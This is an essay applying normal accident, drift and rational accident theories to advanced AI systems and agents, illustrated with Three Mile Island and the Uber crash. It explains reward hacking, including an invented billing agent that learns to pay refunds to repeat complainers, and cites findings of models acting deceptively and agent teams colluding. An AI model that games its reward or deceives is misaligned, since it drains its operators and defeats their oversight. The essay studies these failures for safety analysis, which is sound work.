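# Normal Accidents, Drift into Failure and Rational Accidents in Advanced AI

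## What the three theories try to explain

Normal accidents, drift into failure and rational accidents are three explanations of why complex technologies fail even though nobody intends it and most of the people involved do their jobs. The sociologist Charles Perrow published the idea of normal accidents in the early 1980s, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Two decades later, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker described drift into failure, using an airline crash as a case. John Downer, who studies how engineers come to trust what they know, first wrote about "epistemic accidents" and then, in a 2024 book, about rational accidents. The original cases came from fields such as nuclear power, chemical plants, shipping, aviation, mining and space flight. Researchers have applied the theories to artificial intelligence only recently.

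The three theories try to explain why some disasters happen without any broken part or culprit large enough to account for them. In *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition), Perrow describes a tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, that grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place, and its listed depth dated from a season of high water. The scrape opened a small gash that happened to be exactly where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and a spark ignited it. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Later, when a trained fire party opened a door, three small "empty" gas cylinders exploded just inside. The firefighters mistook this for explosive vapour and gave up on that part of the ship.

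This story involves many faults, including a fire door that somebody had tied open, but each was small compared with the result. Perrow remarks that storing the cylinders elsewhere would hardly have made the ship safer, because nobody could know where the next fire would be.

Perrow attributed such failures to the structure of the system. He argued that when parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned (interactive complexity) and one event quickly forces the next (tight coupling), small failures will eventually combine and get past the safeguards, however good the management is.

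In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker described accidents that develop over time, as financial and competitive pressure slowly moves everyday operations towards the edge of safety. Each step makes sense to the people who take it. His example is an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed in 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. Over the years, the airline had repeatedly lengthened the interval between greasings, and by Dekker's account it broke no rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named a closely related process "normalization of deviance".

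Downer focuses on the limits of engineers' knowledge. Engineers have to act on beliefs that their tests support but cannot prove, partly because no test matches real use in every respect that matters, and some of those beliefs will be false. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines the Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988, after tiny cracks joined up faster than decades of experiments and flying had given anyone reason to expect. The publisher's summary of *Rational Accidents* makes the strong general claim that even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors.

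### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The British sociologist Barry Turner was a forerunner of these theories with *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). Until the late 1970s, Downer writes, the causes of technological disasters were studied almost exclusively by engineers. Turner read the reports of public inquiries to learn what the organisations had believed before each disaster. He found an "incubation period", often years long, in which events at odds with the accepted view of the hazard accumulated until a trigger brought them together. People missed those events for ordinary reasons: a lesser problem distracted them from a larger one, complaints from outsiders were ignored, written precautions were out of date, and people were reluctant to fear the worst. Turner also thought that one person's error could rarely cause a disaster in an area people had believed secure, and wrote that causing one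 takes time and the resources of a large organisation.

Perrow seems to have developed his theory without Turner's book. In a letter printed in *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023), Perrow explained the distance between them by saying that Turner was strongest on culture, while he himself cared about structure and a small set of very risky systems.

They also differed, more deeply, on foresight. Turner called disasters "failures of foresight". If warnings came first, somebody could in principle have heeded them, even if that is very hard in practice. By Downer's reading, most later researchers kept this premise and looked for reasons why people ignore warnings. Perrow dropped it because a stuck valve on the morning of an accident looks like every other stuck valve, and only hindsight shows that it mattered. Downer drops it because a false belief with good evidence behind it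 looks exactly like a true one to the people who hold it. Dekker stays nearer to Turner, since drift leaves traces over the years, but he denies that the traces look like warnings to the people inside the system. For example, the mechanic who greased the Alaska jet's tail at night, wearing a headlamp in the basket of a lift truck, had nothing to report because the job was always like that.

So the theories differ on how much blame makes sense and on how many accidents greater vigilance could prevent. Under Turner's premise, it could in principle prevent a great many, but Perrow and Downer each describe a class of accident that it cannot prevent.

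### Two meanings of "normal"

Perrow called an accident "normal" if the way the system is built makes it inevitable. He was making no claim about how often such accidents happen: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He also did not think that most disasters were normal accidents. He considered Three Mile Island one but, as Downer notes, not the Challenger shuttle disaster, Bhopal or Chernobyl.

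The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, uses "normal" in a different sense from "normal accidents". In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. They say it may transform society, but it is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and it is a mistake to think of it as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

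A technology can be normal in both senses. Nuclear power plants, for example, are not regarded as a separate species, and Perrow placed them among the systems most prone to normal accidents. There is still some tension between the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines its own effects on society. Andrew Hopkins, a critic of Perrow whom Downer quotes, called normal accident theory "unashamedly" determinist because it derives accidents from the properties of the system and leaves little to the people who run it. Someone who trusts institutions to steer AI will probably find Perrow too pessimistic, but calling AI a "normal technology" does not settle that disagreement.

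### The system around the model

All three theories are about sociotechnical systems. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and suppliers that build, run and oversee it. An early death involving a self-driving car shows how much this definition includes.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 reports and documents on the crash. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", and each time it did, it could no longer use her earlier path to predict where she would go. With 1.2 seconds left it registered an emergency. A function meant to reduce false alarms then delayed any emergency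 action for one second. Uber's engineers had assumed that the operator would step in, but the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the collision, and Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so the operator was alone.

The operator and Uber were both at fault. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and Uber had no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for the safety of its road tests. But an account that covered only the operator, or only the software, would leave out most of what happened.

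For an advanced AI system of the kind that companies build today, the same boundary takes in at least these parts:

- the model, the large computer program that produces text, code or actions
- the training process, in which engineers adjust the model on data and on scored practice tasks
- the tools it can use, such as a browser, a command line or a payment system
- the test environment, usually a closed-off set of computers where staff try the model out
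- the monitoring, both software and human, that watches what it does
- the staff who train, test, sell and maintain it
- the suppliers of data, computing power and outside software
- the customers, who connect it to systems of their own
- the overseers, from internal safety teams to auditors and regulators

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, without a person approving each step. For example, it might search a company's files, or change a program and run it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and developers usually run evaluations before a release.

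Reward hacking means earning the score for a task in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent scored on whether a program passes its checks may learn to alter the checks and leave the program broken. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most such policies use evaluation results to decide how strict the precautions should be, so a misleading evaluation can lead to weaker precautions.

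### Small compromises

Much of what follows is about small compromises, which are local decisions that trade some safety margin for speed, lower cost or usefulness and look acceptable on their own. Uber's one-second delay, for example, spared the car needless hard braking but delayed its response in a real emergency. The gain from such a decision is usually easy to measure, but, as Dekker points out, the loss of safety is much harder to quantify. Most small compromises never hurt anyone, and a company that refused them all would never ship a product.

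An invented example shows how several of them can add up. A software company sells an agent that handles billing complaints for an electricity supplier. The agent can read accounts, write to customers and pay refunds. In the course of one year the company takes four decisions:

1. In January the product team raises the largest refund the agent may pay without human approval from £50 to £200, because staff were approving 98 out of 100 such refunds anyway.
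2. In March the monitoring team has its software check one conversation in ten where it used to check them all. The full check was slowing replies and had found almost nothing in a year.
3. In June the training team adds customers' ratings to the score on which the agent trains, because customers find it curt.
4. In August the evaluation team drops a month-long trial with volunteers and keeps a two-day set of scripted tests. The last three versions had scored alike on both.

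The new version goes live in October. It has learned in training that refunds raise ratings, and it pays about £190 to anyone who complains twice, which is a mild form of reward hacking. The scripted tests missed this because they didn't include a second complaint. Customers tell their neighbours, and by Monday morning the agent has paid 40,000 refunds, each within its limit. The monitoring software has checked 4,000 of those conversations one at a time and found nothing wrong.

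Perrow would look at how the four changes interacted. The ratings pushed the agent towards refunds, the higher limit let them through, the reduced monitoring hid the pattern, and payments went out faster than anyone could stop them.

Dekker would look at how the arrangements changed over time. Each team accepted the arrangements it found as normal, and every month without an incident seemed to confirm that the previous change had been safe.

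Downer would ask about the belief that the two-day tests could replace the trial. Three versions in a row had supported that belief, but it was false for the fourth. The trial might have caught the problem, in which case dropping the trial was an avoidable mistake and the case only partly fits Downer's theory. But the trial might also have missed it, because a few hundred volunteers do not swap tips the way a whole city does.

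The example is tidier than any real case because it contains only the decisions that mattered. A real company makes hundreds of similar decisions a year, nearly all of them harmless. An investigator who arrives in November already knows which four to look for, although in August they looked like all the others.

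## Normal accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

Perrow classifies failures by how far the damage spreads through four levels of a system. A part is the smallest piece that can fail, such as a valve. A unit is a group of parts that do one job together, such as a steam generator. Related units form a subsystem, such as a reactor's cooling circuit, and the subsystems together form the system, such as a nuclear power plant. If the damage stays within parts or a single unit, Perrow calls the event an incident, even if it stops production. An accident is a failure of a subsystem or the whole system that damages more than one unit and disrupts the system's output.

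These definitions cover only damage to the system itself. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that an event could therefore kill hundreds of people and still not count as an accident if the equipment was undamaged.

Perrow then divides accidents by how the failures connect. In a component failure accident, one or more failures follow each other in a sequence that the designers expected. In a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Both kinds begin with component failures, so, as Leveson and colleagues note, they differ only in whether people could have anticipated the sequence. The boundary therefore depends on what engineers know. An accident classed as normal when it first happened could be a component failure accident if it happened again ten years later.

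### Complexity and coupling

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected sequence of work or is easy to see. On an assembly line, for example, a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A crane operator who sees a cable giving way above a boiler knows what will happen next, even though nobody planned it, so that interaction is linear too. An interaction is complex if it is unfamiliar or unplanned, and people either cannot see it or cannot make sense of it at the time. Chemical plants, for example, use waste heat from one stage of the process to warm another, so a fault in one place can cause trouble somewhere that seems unrelated.

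The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) lists features that make complex interactions more likely: parts that sit close together, shared connections, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, instruments that show a condition only indirectly, and processes that people do not fully understand. Perrow distinguishes complexity from sophistication, saying that building F-16 fighter planes is difficult but linear, while a university is complex. He also treats complexity as a matter of degree, because most interactions are ordinary and visible even in a nuclear plant.

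Coupling determines what people can do once something has gone wrong. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be paused, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little spare equipment, material or staff. Designers have to think of every buffer and substitute in advance. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. For example, a university can replace an absent teacher or postpone a decision.

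Perrow placed a few dozen kinds of system on a chart with these two properties as its axes. These are some of his examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | dams, power grids, rail and marine transport, airways | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | universities, research and development firms, mining, welfare agencies |

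Normal accidents belong mainly to the top right quarter, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling is not enough by itself. A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can stop the flood once the wall gives way, but people can easily understand what is happening.

A system can also move on the chart. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when separation rules and narrow routes became feasible. The tanker Torrey Canyon moved in the other direction in 1967. Its captain was hurrying to catch high water at a Welsh port, so he took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands at full speed. Fishing boats delayed his turn, and when he finally ordered it, the ship did not respond because he had left the steering on automatic. Perrow thought that the hurry had brought the hazards closer together and used up the slack, which pushed an ordinary voyage towards the complex, tightly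 coupled quarter of the chart.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

The nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had two main water circuits. Water in the primary circuit flowed through the hot core under high pressure. It then passed through steam generators, where its heat turned water in the secondary circuit into steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer kept the pressure in the primary circuit steady, and it had a relief valve on top.

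At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow traces this to a faulty check valve, which let water into the equipment that purified the supply. Staff had noticed the fault and tried to fix it. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts twelve earlier shutdowns of the reactor because of feedwater problems.

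The turbine stopped, as it should have. Emergency pumps started, but their water could not reach the steam generators because somebody had closed two valves for a routine test and left them closed. Steam generators of this design can boil dry in two or three minutes.

With nothing to carry the heat away, the pressure in the primary circuit rose. Within seconds the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down. Up to this point the automatic responses were normal, according to *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. But a core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it still needs water. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure dropped again, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

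An indicator in the control room showed the valve as closed, but it registered only that the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had installed this indicator after an earlier failure of the same valve, and Perrow calls it a "parsimonious step" because it did not measure the valve's actual position. Readings from the drain pipe might have revealed the leak, but nobody could rely on them because the valve had leaked for weeks.

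High-pressure pumps then came on automatically to replace the lost water. The operators saw conflicting readings, with pressure falling in the reactor but rising in the pressurizer. Steam forming in the core was the cause, but the plant had no gauge that directly measured the water level there. The operators had learned in training to fear a completely full pressurizer, which can seriously damage the plant. So they cut the emergency injection to about half, which worsened the water shortage in the core.

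So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. At one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half late. One operator testified that when the pressure in the reactor spiked briefly, "we kind of wrote it off" as a possible instrument fault. After about two hours, a newcomer to the control room realised what was happening. According to BTW Media, the operators ended the leak at about two hours and twenty-two minutes by closing a second valve behind the stuck one. More than half of the core melted, although Perrow's 1981 article still described it as only damaged.

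In his encyclopedia article, Perrow counts four failures: the loss of feedwater, the two closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactor, had evidence before Three Mile Island that such an accident could happen. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had one of the company's reactors. The operators there also cut the injection of cooling water, but the plant was running at only about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer investigated and wrote a memo warning about the operators' mistake. His superiors took up the warning, but it moved slowly through the company. When a colleague eventually asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler,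 he said it was okay, no problem, and hurried off to a meeting. The colleague was unsure which problem he meant. The company had still not warned its customers when the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

According to an article in the magazine of the American Nuclear Society, the accident resulted from two fairly minor omissions in the original safety design, and correcting just one would have prevented it.

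Perrow answers that the memo stands out only in hindsight. The US nuclear regulator was receiving about 2,000 event reports a year and had no reasonable way to analyse them. The operators could not have applied the warning without knowing which kind of accident they were in. After the accident the manufacturer sent out new instructions, but these proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the manufacturer revised them to be closer to the old ones.

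The point about the instructions is strong. The point about hindsight is less convincing because, although one stuck valve looks like another, the memo described the particular mistake that operators would make and why it was dangerous. The accident was very hard for operators to understand in the control room, but much easier for the manufacturer to foresee. In that respect it is closer to Turner's "failures of foresight" than Perrow allows.

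### The argument and its weak points

Perrow's argument can stand without Three Mile Island. It has four premises:

1. Everything in a system can fail: the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.
2. In an interactively complex system, some small failures will combine in ways that nobody has foreseen and get past the safeguards.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before people can understand and stop it.
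4. More safeguards cannot remove the danger, because they bring new parts and new interactions with them.

The conclusion is that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, even if everybody does their job well.

Any part of a system can fail. The claim that designers will not foresee some combinations of failures rests on how many combinations there are. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs, which a determined team might check, but over 166 million possible sets of three. Still, a large number of combinations does not prove that any of them is dangerous, and designers can try to build a system that stays safe whichever parts fail.

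The claim about speed fits Three Mile Island only in part. The steam generators could boil dry within minutes, but the leak went on for more than two hours, long enough for the operators to close a valve. For most of that time, they did not correctly understand what was wrong. Complexity seems to have contributed more to the damage than coupling did.

The conclusion that accidents are inevitable also includes no timeframe. An accident that is certain only over a million years need not worry anybody, so the importance of the conclusion depends largely on how likely an accident is in a given year.

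### How unlikely is a coincidence?

Suppose that a plant has 1,000 parts and that each is in a failed state one moment in a thousand. This is not an absurd figure. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that, with one or two thousand valves in the plant, they expected at times to find one or two in the wrong position. The number of different sets of three parts, or triples, is

1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6 = 166,167,000

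If the parts fail independently, the chance that any given triple has failed at a given moment is one in a billion. Multiplying this by the number of triples gives an average of 0.17 failed triples at any moment. Nearly all triples are harmless, but suppose one in a million is dangerous, which makes 166 in the whole plant. The chance that one of those 166 has failed at a given moment is about one in six million. If a year contains a million independent moments, the plant has an accident about every six years.

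Downer describes the same reasoning in words. Engineers disregard billions-to-one coincidences, but in a system with millions of interacting parts, there are billions of opportunities for them to occur.

The accident rate is very sensitive to how often parts fail, because three have to fail together. If production pressure doubles every part's failure rate, accidents become eight times as frequent, or one every nine months. Better maintenance that halves the parts' failure rate reduces accidents to one every 48 years. Perrow's flat statement in 1981 that normal accidents "cannot be prevented" obscures how much good management can matter, even if it can never bring the risk to zero.

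Assuming that parts fail independently can make the estimated accident rate too low or too high. Parts often fail together because a flood, a bad batch of components or a tired maintenance crew affects several at once. If one such cause disables a single dangerous triple in one moment out of a million, it produces an accident a year, six times as many as all 166 dangerous triples produce by chance.

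The moments are not independent either. A million moments a year is about one every half minute, and a valve left closed in the morning is probably still closed at lunchtime. If a typical failure lasts a day, a year contains only 365 independent chances for an accident, and the same calculation gives one accident in about 16,500 years.

So the calculation is a good reason not to dismiss a combination merely because it is improbable. It does not show how often normal accidents happen, because that depends on how many combinations are dangerous, and if Perrow is right, nobody can list the dangerous ones in advance.

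### When a safeguard adds a hazard

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, such as a second pump, sensor or inspector in case the first fails. This works well if the two fail independently, but often they don't. Leveson and colleagues recount that managers launched the space shuttle Challenger on its last flight partly because they trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed. The failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

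A safeguard can also start the trouble. In 1980, American early-warning computers twice falsely reported a missile attack. Perrow explains that the system constantly sent a test message to the command posts to confirm that the line was open. The message had the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip turned zeros into twos, so the test message reported an attack. Officers had other checks, satellites and radar, which detected no launch, and they dismissed the second alarm in less than three minutes.

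Perrow is therefore right that safeguards add interactions, but making a system safer does not always make it more complex. Leveson and colleagues call redundancy one of the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. Engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, separate parts that affect one another, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. These measures can leave the system simpler, and they are the best answer to the fourth premise of Perrow's argument.

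### Who should decide in an emergency?

Tightly coupled systems need central control because events move fast, the steps have a fixed order, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But complex systems need decentralized control, because the people closest to the equipment are the most likely to understand an unusual combination of small faults. They need freedom to investigate and to depart from the manual.

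A complex, tightly coupled system needs centralised and decentralised control at once. Perrow said of his attempts to solve this, "we could not find a way to have both." He also thought managers and designers were biased towards centralisation, and feared that dangerous technologies would give them a reason to build authoritarian organisations.

Leveson and colleagues describe a special case in which the dilemma goes away. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Nobody needs to understand the whole situation, because the sailor can only call off the landing, which is nearly always safe since the plane flies on over empty sea. At a busy airport, calling off a landing can be dangerous. Some pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

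The operators at Three Mile Island were in a worse position than either. They believed that too much water could damage the plant, but too little water melted the core, and even the experts changed their minds about the right rule after the accident. When nobody knows which action is safe, moving the decision up or down the hierarchy will not help much.

### Organisations that seem to escape

A group of researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, instead looked for organisations that ran hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of power grids. These high reliability organisations, as they called them, had skilled staff, stable technical processes and leaders who gave safety high priority. They also kept learning from problems and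 had people duplicate one another's checks. On a carrier, for example, at least three people controlled the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane. If such organisations can avoid disaster for decades, accidents in dangerous systems seem less inevitable.

But these systems may not be both complex and tightly coupled, as Perrow's theory requires. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with few links between them and left enough distance between planes for controllers to correct their mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert their planes. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations know "almost everything technical" about what they do. Where that is true, few unforeseen interactions remain.

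The researchers also chose only organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether those organisations' habits made them safe, since others with the same habits might have had accidents. Perrow had doubts about the interviews too, and in the 1999 edition of his book he admitted that the air traffic controllers he had interviewed gave answers that reflected the presumptions of his questions. The writer William Langewiesche, who did not make those assumptions, found that controllers judged themselves mainly by how efficiently they filled the landing slots.

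The high reliability school still has some strong evidence. Leveson and colleagues point to SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that protects submarines from flooding. In the 45 years before their article, the Navy lost no submarine in the programme to hull failure. But few companies are in SUBSAFE's position. It has a single narrow purpose and no competitors, and flooding is bad for every other goal the Navy has.

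In a 1993 study, the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system to see whether normal accident theory or high reliability theory explained them better. According to Perrow, high reliability theory did worse, because training was ineffective, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and safety lost out to the interests of rival groups. Sagan later argued that redundancy may do more harm than good.

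Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues observe that the near misses Sagan collected could support either side of the debate. The false missile warnings of 1980 are similarly ambiguous, since a cheap chip set off an alarm about nuclear war, but people with other instruments quickly saw that it was false. Near misses prove that dangerous combinations of failures occur. To judge how close they came to disaster, a researcher would also need to know how many safeguards remained and how independent they were.

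### A small class with blurred edges

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Perrow agrees that the category is small. In his encyclopedia article, he describes component failure accidents as "vastly more frequent" and adds the Exxon Valdez oil spill to the well-known disasters he does not count as normal accidents. He considered normal accidents important because a few of them could kill very large numbers of people, and he advised abandoning some technologies for this reason.

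Perrow argues that catastrophes are rare because several conditions must coincide. A disaster like the gas leak at Bhopal requires a failure in the plant, a large quantity of poison, the right wind and a nearby population that has not been warned. He cites a US government count of 17 releases with the potential of Bhopal at American plants in 20 years, none of which met the other conditions. These releases were not necessarily normal accidents, but they show that a good safety record can depend heavily on luck.

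Hopkins's complaint that the concepts are ill-defined is harder to answer. Perrow never gave a way to measure complexity or coupling, and placed industries on his chart by judgement. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he conceded that he might have inferred a system's position partly from how often it had accidents. If so, the chart cannot be evidence that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents. Leveson and colleagues also find that the chart matches the accident record poorly. Perrow put aircraft in the most dangerous quarter, but commercial flying is very safe. He put mining among the loosely coupled systems, though it has always been dangerous.

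That comparison is not quite fair, because Perrow's claim was about the kind of accident a system is prone to, and he regarded most mining accidents as component failures. A fair test would rate individual plants for complexity and coupling without looking at their accident records, then count only the accidents in which failures combined unexpectedly. This would be difficult because investigators would have to agree on what people should have expected.

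Hopkins also argues that some attempts to improve the theory have replaced it with a different one. Sagan, for example, added group interests to the explanation, and Perrow welcomed the addition. But the original theory was about accidents that happen even in well-run organisations. If accidents happen because rival groups neglect safety, a better-run organisation could presumably prevent some of them.

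### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson and colleagues think that Perrow and his opponents both confuse reliability with safety because they treat accidents as the result of component failures. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never starts up is safe but unreliable.

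The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander during its descent to Mars is a clear example of an accident in which the parts involved worked correctly. When the spacecraft extended its legs, the movement produced a brief false signal, as expected. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The designers had overlooked how the legs, software and engines would interact, and a second copy of each would not have prevented the crash.

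This is a good objection to Perrow's definition, which requires failures. It is a much weaker objection to his main idea, since an unforeseen interaction destroyed the spacecraft very quickly. By 1999 Perrow was willing to drop the requirement. He praised a study by Scott Snook, a political scientist at West Point, of two American fighter jets that shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook called the shootdown a normal accident without failures, because it resulted from small, practical departures from procedure, none of them significant alone.

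The deeper disagreement is about how much freedom designers have. Leveson and colleagues stress that engineers design systems from scratch and can usually choose how complex and tightly coupled they will be. They deny, for example, that all nuclear plants must be equally risky. Perrow accepted part of this. He noted that the jet engine is simpler, in his sense, than the piston engine it replaced, and that Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones, but less efficient.

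But many systems are not designed from scratch. In a study of refineries that Perrow discusses, the largest and most complex were also the oldest, at about 70 years. Their owners had added, linked and replaced processes for longer than anybody who worked there could remember. Perrow says computer programs have grown in a similar way.

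## Complexity and coupling in AI systems

Perrow's chart has no entry for AI, so later writers have added one. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argued that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He gave four reasons: people cannot fully understand or test what a learned program will do, it often acts faster than they can intervene, the organisations that run it have other aims besides safety, and competition gives them a reason to deploy it too soon. Only the first two concern complexity and coupling, while the last two describe pressure on management, which Perrow's original theory was meant to hold without.

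Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, added two points to Perrow's chart, placing them by judgement as he had. They classed "current AI" as complex but loosely coupled and "future AI" as complex and tightly coupled, because they expected engineers to connect more and more models to one another. They concluded that a normal accident was only a matter of time. They also cited Chernobyl as the kind of disaster Perrow had described, although according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he attributed it to serious managerial failures.

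One point on the chart cannot represent all AI, because the same model can suggest a title for a poem or trade shares. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related argument that anyone who applies Perrow to an AI deployment needs to describe the interactions in it. Those interactions differ between a model on its own, an agent with tools, and an economy in which many firms rely on a few models.

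### The model on its own

A language model computes its output from billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Bianchi and colleagues cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a 2020 model, as a sign of complexity. But complexity depends on whether the parts interact in unplanned ways, and size alone is little evidence of that. Perrow, for example, considered a fighter plane sophisticated but still linear.

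Older translation programs worked in separate steps, such as labelling the parts of speech and then choosing the word endings, and engineers could check the result of each step. Modern programs translate in a single process, without those checkpoints. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites research finding that models that produce insecure computer code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated subjects. Perrow's chemical plants can surprise their operators in a similar way.

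Perrow's theory fits the model badly in one respect, because his accidents begin with parts that fail, and parameters do not break or jam. A model that gives a terrible answer has usually carried out its calculation correctly. Such a failure is more like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part worked as specified.

A model on its own is loosely coupled. Nobody can step in halfway through a calculation, but the output text does nothing until somebody acts on it. Maas makes an exception to his own argument for programs that advise courts on sentencing. He accepts that bias in such a program is a serious problem, but courts act slowly, which gives people some time to spot errors or look for odd patterns in the results. Developers can also add slack by keeping the earlier model as a backup, which costs much less than a second cooling pump. They can then release the new version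 to a small group of users first and switch back if something goes wrong.

So a model on its own belongs near Perrow's universities, which are complex and loosely coupled. Kolt and colleagues describe a link between models that is harder to loosen. AI-written text ends up on the internet and then in the training data of later models, so errors can build up from one generation to the next. This happens slowly, but developers find it hard to detect and remove AI-written text, and they cannot easily replace internet data with a clean alternative.

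### Tools and other agents

When a model can use tools, its output is an action, and the slack between the output and its effect may disappear. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that few systems fed one model's output into another, but that is no longer true. By the end of 2025, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) described agents as widely adopted for real-world tasks and compared several ways of making them work in teams.

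Researchers tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks included web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game and programming. Every combination had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so that differences in the results would come from the team structure. Errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and their results were combined without checking, compared with 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked the work first.

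The agents with the worst figure did not communicate with one another, so this is not Perrow's tight coupling, in which one error forces the next, although it looks similar. They lacked a check, and adding a coordinator reduced the spread of errors even though it created new links. This counts against the idea that safeguards in complex systems mostly add danger. But adding checks did not always improve performance. In planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent, while in financial analysis a coordinated team did 80.8 per cent better. These figures are differences in test scores, which are weak evidence about rare and harmful combinations of failures.

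Other studies looked for behaviour that appears only in groups. According to *The CASE Framework* (2026), groups of 24 to 200 agents that repeatedly played coordination games developed shared conventions and biases that no single agent had. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on teams of agents in companies, cites a study of fifteen such risks, including collusion, conformity and deference to authority. Existing safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them in that study.

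That is close to what Perrow had in mind, since every part can pass its own check while the whole goes wrong. But researchers design such experiments to bring out group effects, so the results do not show how often these effects cause harm in ordinary use. Many failures of agent teams are also more mundane. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes a classification that sorts them into faults in the system's design, in the coordination between agents and in the checking of their work. Perrow would probably call many of these component failures, because a careful designer could expect them.

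Human review is the most obvious way to loosen the coupling. Bianchi and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that takes instructions through a language model, and suggest a screen that asks the passenger to confirm each operation. Maas is more doubtful. He describes American crews of the Patriot air defence system who could refuse the computer's requests but approved even wrong ones out of habit. In the invented example of the refund agent, staff had been approving 98 out of 100 refunds before the company raised the limit. The delay added by a confirmation screen is useful only if someone uses it to check the operation.

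Returning to an earlier model helps less with an agent than with a model that only writes text. The company in the example could have restored the old version on Monday morning, but by then it had already paid £7.6 million in 40,000 refunds of about £190 each. How tightly an agent is coupled therefore depends mostly on what it may do without approval and whether anybody can undo those actions. Letting an agent send payments itself, instead of drafting them for a clerk to send, moves it from near the universities on the chart towards the chemical plants.

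Maas notes that AI is arguably more flexible than a nuclear plant. The owner of an AI agent can quickly loosen its coupling by revoking its permission to make payments, which has no equivalent in a reactor. Someone can tighten the agent's coupling just as easily and, as with the Torrey Canyon, may do so only to save time.

### Rating a system before it fails

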